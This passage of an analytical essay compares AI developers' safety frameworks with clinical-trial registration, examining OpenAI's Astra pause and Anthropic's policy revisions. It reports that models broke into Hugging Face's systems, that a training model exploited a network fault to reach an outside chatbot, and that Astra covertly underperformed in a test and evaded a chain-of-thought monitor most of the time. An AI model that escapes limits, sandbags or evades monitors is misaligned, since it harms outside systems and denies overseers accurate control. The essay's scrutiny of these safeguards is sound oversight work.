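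| Cut-off | No published score | Ten attacks; an unfinished test counts as reaching the cut-off |
| Deadline | "Large-scale internal deployment" | Before more than 100 employees can use the model |
| Action | Safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" | Limit the model to 100 employees until a monitor that can block its actions has stopped 95 of 100 sabotage attempts staged by an outside team |
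| Decision-maker | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The head of safety, whom the chief executive can overrule only in a signed public statement |
| Disclosure | Results for major deployments, redacted or summarised where necessary | The score, the decision and the monitor's results within 30 days |

Under this version, GPT-5.3-Codex, with 12 attacks, would have triggered the safeguards, and GPT-5.2-Codex, with eight, would not have. But a cut-off of ten is easy to choose once both scores are known, so the example does not show that ten is the right number.

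Companies reply that precise thresholds set early may prove wrong. OpenAI, for example, used to check safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, but has had to abandon this method, which it called "flawed" in 2025. A binding promise to use it would have committed the company to a test it no longer trusted. In September 2026 OpenAI again said it expected its practices to evolve. Gallagher cites a related argument from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

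Changing a test can change whether a model crosses a cut-off. OpenAI added four scenarios to its set of simulated attacks for the GPT-5.3-Codex release. The model completed 10 of the 11 older scenarios (91%) but only two of the four new ones, which lowered its overall score to 80%. If OpenAI had set a cut-off of 85%, the model would have crossed it on the old set but not on the expanded one.

A developer can deal with this without going back to vague wording by registering a cut-off for its next model only and naming the exact version of the test. If it later replaced the test, it could publish results from both versions for one release, as the remdesivir team did with its old and new outcomes. The developer could still add safeguards it had not promised if the cut-off proved too lax. If the cut-off proved too strict, it would have to delay a harmless model or publicly explain why it was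 changing the cut-off.

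## What developers did when a model crossed a registered threshold

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Astra triggered this promise in August 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the pause that followed as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

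### Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI was already tightening its research systems that summer because other models it was testing, not Astra, had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. By early August, Astra was a strong working model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had solved ten long-running mathematical problems for about $2,000 each.

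On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it had begun monitoring every task in which Astra acted as an agent. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release. The company never suggested that it might shelve the model, and three days later Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing "some portions" of the work and would eventually release Astra.

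OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

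The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and said its safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

### Promise and action

OpenAI made several promises about Critical models, and it kept some more fully than others.

| What OpenAI promised in 2025 | What it did in 2026 |
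|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements and let other Astra work continue |
| Protect a model during development if it has reached Critical or is forecast to | Began isolating, encrypting and monitoring Astra 25 days before confirming the rating |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Rated Astra under the 2025 text |
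| Have the Safety Advisory Group assess the safeguards and the company's leadership decide | Followed this procedure for the public release |
| Publish the tests, the results and the reasons for release, redacted where necessary | Published a long safety report on release day and kept the full safeguards report private |

The missed update is the clearest failure. OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The early protection of Astra is the clearest success, because the company could have waited for a firm rating before spending money on protection.

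Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when it specified the Critical standards. It did not have to publish them or get any outsider to agree that they were adequate. If the security requirements OpenAI announced on 7 August were the Critical standards, the halt ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI then protected the model during development, as the framework next required, and stopped any work that lacked the protection.

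OpenAI could also argue that the halt did not apply in August. The framework requires the halt for models that reach Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. For models forecast to reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards and "extreme caution", but does not mention a halt.

OpenAI's later statements make it unlikely that the standards were complete on 7 August. On 18 August the company wrote that, in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. On 1 September it wrote that it had held back certain larger training runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment. So in the second half of August it was apparently still deciding what large runs needed. Smaller-scale training continued in the meantime, though the framework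 makes no exception for small runs.

OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out whether it was Critical, and to train it further so that it would refuse harmful requests. A total halt would have prevented both. OpenAI described the smaller-scale work as a way to study the model's behaviour and test safeguards, and it moved safety work to the secure systems first. A sensible protocol would probably exempt this kind of work, but OpenAI had written "halt further development" without including an exemption or defining "development".

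On balance, OpenAI paused less than it had promised. It let part of Astra's development continue while it was still settling the rules for the rest, and the longest hold it described was on training for future versions of Astra, not the version it released in September. The company was open about which work it had paused, but it did not acknowledge that this was less than a halt or say when it had specified the Critical standards. Readers could discover the discrepancy only by comparing the August posts with the 2025 framework, much as the Oxford researchers had to compare trial papers with registry entries.

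### Who decided that the safeguards were good enough

The framework's appendix sets standards only for High capability. For Critical capability, OpenAI described its safeguards in a series of posts and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. OpenAI did not set out a separate Critical standard that outsiders could check these safeguards against.

OpenAI described some of the safeguards in detail. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Other safeguards are described much more vaguely. For example, OpenAI required "stronger isolation" for jobs that run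 code written by a model, but did not publish a test that the isolation had to pass.

According to the system card, OpenAI staff compiled an internal safeguards report before the release, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report because it thought the full version contained information that could help attackers. OpenAI followed the procedure it had promised, but the company was judging its own work against a standard it had not published. The post announcing that the large training run had restarted does not name anyone who approved the restart.

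Outside organisations tested Astra before release, but OpenAI did not give any of them a veto. Four private firms tried to defeat the model's safeguards and found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute studied whether people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade such monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so. It also ran short of time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

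Monitoring was one of OpenAI's main safeguards, but the company's own results on it were mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. In one test in the system card, researchers told each model to get some questions about dangerous subjects wrong on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

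Other results were more reassuring. When researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that could see the model's actions and reasoning caught every successful attack. Without that instruction, Astra left the decoys alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked them in more than half of the runs. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a dated note to the system card, warning that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable.

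If a model with High or Critical capability turns out to be able to undermine its safeguards, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to show that they work anyway. The company may well have done so in the unpublished report. But because OpenAI set no public limit on how often a monitor could miss something, outsiders can't tell whether a catch rate below 11% counted as a failure, or whether the better results made up for it.

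### Calling the model Critical

OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold, on evidence that left it some room to argue otherwise.

The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts tested Astra on widely used, well-protected software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in both without human direction. It spent 29 hours on the browser, plus another 12 after the experts realised that their first target lacked some of the protections in the public release. Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

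OpenAI had also left itself free to decide either way. The system card gives cut-offs for biology, where Astra scored 56% on a set of virology questions with a cut-off of 31%, but none for cybersecurity. A company determined to avoid the Critical rating could have cited Irregular's results and kept Astra at High.

The rating had commercial uses too. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article, reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A model officially rated as able to break into well-protected systems is an impressive product to offer defenders. At launch, OpenAI gave full access to Astra's cyber capabilities only to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. Still, the rating brought delay and expense, which OpenAI accepted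 when it could have argued for a lower rating.

### Separating the framework from the break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face would have given OpenAI reason to slow down even if it had never published a framework. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two days before the company announced its concern about Astra, Michael Dalton said that it had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

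The two-week training pause also seems to have been mainly a response to the break-in. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused certain training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems. It did not publish the pause's start and end dates, so some or all of the pause may have come before the warning about Astra. A spokesperson gave Forlini and other reporters a similar explanation for the late release, saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

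In August, however, OpenAI had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The two statements are compatible, because this one explains the safeguards and the other explains the delay. OpenAI also had a reason to present the safeguards as planned, since a company looks careless if it tightens its rules only after its models have attacked someone.

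A few measures are more clearly tied to the threshold. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security requirements to Astra and to all cyber-related work, and paused jobs that did not meet them. The system card likewise describes strict controls after the break-in and further ones after the finding about Astra. The hold on the largest training run is harder to tie to either event, because OpenAI attributed its slower pace to both.

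The framework probably also affected what the public learned. It gave OpenAI an established name for what it had found and gave readers a document to look up. Without it, the company could have quietly tightened security on Astra and announced the model when it was ready. Within days, journalists were comparing OpenAI's actions with its earlier promise.

OpenAI was under pressure from its own staff as well. Its head of safety systems and several other senior safety or ethics staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Sam Altman gave a reason closer to the framework, writing that "we always said we would take action" if models' capabilities outstripped safety work. His explanation is consistent with OpenAI caring about its public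 promises, but it was also a convenient way to justify a pause the company needed anyway.

### Two cheaper promises

Developers had reached published thresholds twice in 2025, and on both occasions the promise was easier to keep.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It had amended the security standard a few days earlier. Like OpenAI with Astra in early August, Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold. It considered the safeguards ready, so it did not have to pause.

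The policy had its effect before any model reached the threshold, in the preparatory work that Karnofsky described. Because Anthropic was preparing in advance, it could do this work while developing the model, and competitors gained little in the meantime.

OpenAI responded similarly in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached High capability, the company published plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. The framework requires security controls for such a model and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. It does not require the company to stop development, so OpenAI could keep training while it prepared.

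That decision was a precaution, and more than a year later it still was. According to the Astra system card, the model exceeded the cut-offs on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI was considering retiring two of those because models had become too good at them. The company still treated Astra as High, while noting that laboratory studies might eventually change its mind. OpenAI has therefore kept paying for safeguards against a danger it has not established, and users have had some requests refused by mistake. This is some evidence that a published threshold can keep a precaution in place. But OpenAI also had other reasons to keep it, since a biological attack planned with its model would be a disaster for the company whatever its framework required.

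In all three cases the developer acted before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold, which is more than a sceptic might have expected. But in the two 2025 cases the developer had promised only to add safeguards. The developer in the Astra case was the only one that had promised to stop, and it did less than it had promised. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what we would expect if the argument from time inconsistency is right.

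The length of the delay is a poor guide to how much the promise mattered. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period, so on her view a short pause is fine if the safeguards are ready. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. Astra was a few weeks late, so we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had needed another six months.

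### A rival that did not pause

The closest comparison is Anthropic, which by then no longer had a pledge to pause. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic published a report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

The companies' frameworks may not explain why OpenAI halted and Anthropic carried on. Only OpenAI's framework included a halt, but the companies also differed in other ways. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but only after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection during testing. Anthropic argued that its existing safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. If that was true, Anthropic had less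 reason to stop, with or without a pledge. Altman was also saying that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which would worry a company whatever its framework required.

A more informative case would be a developer that had not had a break-in, reached its published threshold, and stopped work for months while a rival that had a similar model but had made no such promise kept going.

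## How developers have rewritten their protocols

Researchers may change the plan for a clinical trial if they date, declare and explain the change. The remdesivir team did this when it replaced its primary outcome, and could also show that the statisticians who proposed the new outcome had not seen any results.

The same standard suggests four questions to ask when an AI developer amends its safety framework:

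- Did the developer make the change before or after it knew that the old rule was about to cost it something?
- Did the change loosen the protocol or tighten it?
- Did the developer publish the change and the reason for it?
- Who approved it?

The timing of a change matters mainly when the change loosens a rule. A company that relaxes a threshold years before any model comes near it may just have thought of a better threshold, but if the company relaxes it just before a release, people may suspect that the new model prompted the change.

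### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic lists eight dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. For four of the eight, it links to a "redline", a copy with the changes marked. This is close to what a trial registry offers, except that the company keeps the archive itself.

In October 2024, Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy and a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, though the policy arguably required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. The tests in one subject were not designed to establish the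 sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was meant to allow for further scaling between tests.

Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at more than minimal risk, and it was more open about its deviations than most of the trial authors in the surveys. But it responded to the missed deadline partly by allowing six months between tests in its new policy instead of three, which it said would prevent rushed, low-quality work. The longer interval may well do that, but it also means that a later review would find fewer breaches even if the company tested no more promptly than before.

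The same version loosened a clause about competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text let Anthropic relax its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, the company could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, mostly added detail. Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

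### Eight days before ASL-3

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which requires it to protect model weights from theft. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a capable government had recruited or coerced. An amended footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

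Anthropic had been publishing plans for ASL-3 since October 2024, so by mid-May it must have known it might soon have to meet the standard. The amendment made the standard easier to meet. Anthropic published the change with a redline, described it as "a minor revision", and referred readers to a changelog in the policy for details.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 covered sophisticated insiders, and the new footnote settled that. Anthropic also did not abandon protection against insiders. Its 2024 plans included an insider-threat programme, and its February 2026 roadmap includes a goal of using AI to search internal records for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI models. But protection against the most skilled insiders was now a goal rather than a requirement.

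If the old text did require that protection and Anthropic could not have changed it, the company would have had to delay the model, finish the security work, or release the model and admit that it fell short of the standard. Amending the footnote allowed the company to activate ASL-3 without admitting to any gap.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic described its old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It also turned some of its own future obligations, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. The new policy describes safeguards for only the next level of capability beyond current models, while the old one covered the next two. Anthropic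 kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3.

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. Tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". Anthropic had considered defining its higher safeguard levels so that they would be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It decided instead to rewrite the policy openly "before we reach these higher levels".

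That account of the timing is only partly convincing. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling out that threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Under the old policy, if a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with aims of its own and explaining how it had dealt with them.

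Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The only remaining threshold for AI research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic previously used this definition for the higher of its two thresholds. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to writing an affirmative case, though it recommends that the industry produce something similar.

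Karnofsky had been pushing Anthropic to rewrite the policy for a year, so the change was not impulsive. When the company launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model, and it did so for Opus 4.6. Even so, the people rewriting the threshold knew that their latest model was close to it, while the remdesivir statisticians had no comparable knowledge about their drug.

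Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with more reporting. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models it thinks pose significant extra risk. In the report, it has to explain why it decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund write that no other leading AI company does this in a structured way. Anthropic also added the roadmap of public goals, which it describes as nonbinding.

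Neither addition gives outsiders much control. An independent reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if it both covers a "highly capable" model, a category with a very high threshold, and has been significantly redacted for publication. None of Anthropic's models met those conditions when version 3.0 appeared, although the company was already running trial reviews.

Some of the early roadmap goals were also undemanding. Anthropic had achieved two of them by 2 April, five weeks after publishing the list. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security, which is much easier than completing them. The company replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

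### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, though it withdrew the promise before any model had required a pause under its policy. That distinction is little comfort to people who joined the company, or argued against stricter laws, because of the promise. Williams and Freund agree with Karnofsky that the commitment had always been conditional, but say Anthropic gave people the impression that it was binding and failed to correct them.

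Their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the commitment but use the clause about competitors to carry on, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

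Candour is better than a promise that nobody intends to keep. But if candour were enough to justify an amendment, any company could drop any expensive commitment by saying, truthfully, that it would not have honoured it. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Either would have been far less burdensome than a pause and easy to check.

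Anthropic revised the policy three more times in the next three months. In version 3.1, it specified that its threshold for AI research meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. The company said this did not significantly change the policy, but it ruled out the productivity reading, which a model would probably satisfy sooner because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

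### What OpenAI removed in April 2025

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. In the new text, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so it was rewriting its thresholds shortly before it expected to need them. Three months later, it treated a model as High in biology. Revising thresholds at such a time can be sensible preparation, but it also lets a developer drop inconvenient commitments before they apply.

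The most visible change was the removal of persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the tracked risks. OpenAI introduced five criteria for the risks it would track. One required severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit. It would instead restrict political uses of its products and investigate misuse after release.

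Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that experts disagreed about how the update treated persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of a biological attack. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried more about the general pattern and said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them.

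OpenAI at least declared this change and gave a reason that outsiders could dispute, although it wrote the criteria and dropped the risk in the same document. Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) covered manipulation again in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four kinds of risk. This has changed little in practice so far. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" in the framework, and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

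OpenAI was less open about narrowing its promise to test fine-tuned models, which it left out of the list of twelve key changes at the back of the 2025 document. Fine-tuning gives a finished model extra training for a particular purpose. Someone could fine-tune a model to help with a weapon, so a test of the ordinary model might underestimate the danger. In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The 2025 text mentions such testing mainly for models whose weights the company plans to release. It also exempts most fine-tuned versions of a model from additional safety measures if the original fell below the High threshold.

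Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the omission and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy with the update overall. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compares the two texts and alleges that OpenAI had never kept the promise about fine-tuned versions or a promise to have independent third parties audit its test results. The new framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it.

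If the allegations are right, OpenAI changed its plan to match what it had already been doing. Some of the trial teams the Oxford researchers caught wanted to do the same with their registry entries. The new text was more honest than the old, as the commentary concedes, but someone who read only the new one would not know the company had once promised more.

OpenAI also made the framework stricter in places. The 2023 version had one sentence on misalignment, while the 2025 version requires safeguards against it for some internal uses of a model. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now release riskier ones with suitable precautions. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so this change is smaller than it sounds.

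### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might be a Critical model, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one and covers both training and release. Axios reported that most of the existing framework dated from 2023.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. On 28 September, it was still "working on a framework to codify" its new training practices. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no new Preparedness Framework, although the company updated its Model Spec, a separate document about how its models should behave.

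In the meantime OpenAI has described its new rules in a series of posts, the fullest of which is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises it. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, and it can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

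The Japanese report also describes a second, little-noticed pause. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the task after two and a half hours. It then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

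OpenAI's 2025 framework did not require that pause. If the company finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework commits it only to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. A serious fault was apparently enough to make OpenAI stop, even though it had not published a promise to do so.

The incident also shows a disadvantage of announcing rules in blog posts. If the September alert was of the most serious kind, staff took far longer to stop the task than the 30 minutes OpenAI had described in August. But OpenAI had presented that limit as part of its "current implementation", not as a commitment, so it could miss the limit without breaking its protocol.

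It is also unclear how OpenAI has organised the staff who carry out the framework. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the *Financial Times* had reported the preparedness team's disbanding in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### The amendments compared

Anthropic and OpenAI each make the final decision on amendments internally. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its agreement, and OpenAI amends its framework by the same procedure it uses to approve safeguards.

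| Amendment | Was the old rule about to cost the company something? | Direction | Reason published? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | It had just missed a testing deadline | Mixed, with less frequent tests | Yes, with a list of lapses | Board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Yes, ASL-3 took effect eight days later | Looser | Change declared as minor, details left to a changelog | Board, after consulting the trust |
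| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Probably, since a model was close to one threshold | Looser on pausing and future security, tighter on reporting | Yes, at length | Board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | No sign of it | Tighter | Change declared, little explanation | Board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It expected to reach thresholds soon | Mixed | Yes for persuasion, no for fine-tuned models | Chief executive or delegate |
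| OpenAI rewrite, announced August 2026 | Yes, Astra was near or at Critical | Unknown until the text appears | Yes, in general terms | Chief executive or delegate |

The table covers only the two companies that published the first frameworks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, and their amendments could do better or worse on the same test.

Both companies explained their largest changes well. Their weakest disclosures concern two narrow changes, one in a footnote and the other missing from a list, which few readers would have found unaided. The companies give reasons for their changes more often than trial researchers, who seldom explain why they switched an outcome. They do worse on timing, because they loosened several rules when those rules were close to becoming a burden.

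### What an amendable protocol still constrains

Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents. If a developer can rewrite its protocol whenever it likes, the protocol may oblige it only to announce the change. Anthropic promises to publish each version by the day it takes effect, but OpenAI, though it explains who approves amendments, makes no general promise to announce them.

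In practice, the old rules have constrained the companies a little more than this, because rewriting a protocol takes time. The ASL-3 requirement remained in force while Karnofsky was pushing for version 3.0, and Anthropic built and activated the safeguards. OpenAI was late with its rewrite, so its promise to halt development was still in force when Astra approached the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had finished in July, the promise might have been gone by then.

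A developer that wanted its protocol to bind could make it slow to change. If Anthropic had been required to give 90 days' notice before loosening a rule, the footnote of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. Anthropic could still have released Claude Opus 4 in May, but if the old standard did cover sophisticated insiders, it would have had to declare for almost three months that it fell short. That would have been a modest burden, and readers would have learned something useful about Anthropic's security.

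The same notice period would have had little effect on version 3.0. Anthropic would have had to keep its pause commitment until 25 May 2026, but it could have avoided that delay by starting the process three months sooner. Notice periods prevent last-minute amendments, but they do not stop a company that foresees a burdensome obligation a year ahead.

People would also disagree about which changes count as loosening. A developer should be free to tighten a rule immediately, but most of the large revisions tightened some rules and loosened others, so someone would have to sort the changes clause by clause. The company that wrote them is poorly placed to do this. For example, Anthropic regarded its new definition of faster AI progress as a clarification, but a critic could call it a higher threshold.

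Anthropic could require the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust before loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy. This would make an inconvenient rule harder to remove without preventing the company from correcting a mistaken one.

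## Which checks and penalties improved compliance in medicine

Making a protocol harder to rewrite achieves little unless its author follows it. Medicine has tried for two decades to get researchers to follow registration rules, using emails, threatened fines, public rankings and journal rejections.

Researchers who run a trial should register it before it starts, post its results on the registry after it ends, and report the registered outcomes in any journal paper. A team can do one of these well and neglect the others. US law requires the first two for certain trials but leaves the content of journal papers to the journals.

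The table lists the main checks by strength of evidence, starting with randomised trials. A check near the top did not necessarily work better than one further down.

| Check | Best evidence | What it was aimed at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing researchers about their legal duty | Randomised trial | Posting results | 24% posted within six months, against 14% without an email |
| Giving peer reviewers the registry details | Randomised trial at 13 journals | Reporting the registered outcomes | No detectable improvement |
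| Refusing to publish unregistered trials | Before and after, with a sudden jump | Registering | 73% more registrations in under five months |
| Reviewing the plan before results exist | Comparison of papers whose authors chose the format | Reporting results whatever they show | 44% positive results, against 96% in ordinary papers |
| Public tracking and political pressure | Before and after, with no control group | Posting results | Overdue US trials without results fell from 36% to about 22% |
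| Fines | None imposed | Posting results | Unknown |

### An email about the law

In *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*, Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested a very inexpensive check. They found 379 phase IV trials, which study drugs already on the market, that had reached their completion date more than a year earlier without posting results, and emailed the people responsible for a randomly chosen half. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the email looked like a survey asking why the results were missing, but its real purpose was to remind recipients of the law.

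After three months, 19% of the trials in the email group had posted results, compared with 13% of the others, a gap that could have been due to chance. After six months, the figures were 24% and 14%, a gap less likely to be due to chance. Roughly every ten emails led to one extra set of results.

More than three-quarters of the trials in the email group still had no reported results after six months. The study also measured only whether results appeared, and did not assess whether they were complete or matched the registered plan. Outsiders would struggle to repeat it for thousands of trials because the registry removes contact details from its public entries once a trial has closed.

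Emails seem to help with registration too. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a 2023 study in which the German trial registry emailed some of the researchers who had started registering a trial but left the form as a draft. Five weeks later, 11% of those trials were fully registered, compared with 4% of trials whose researchers got no email.

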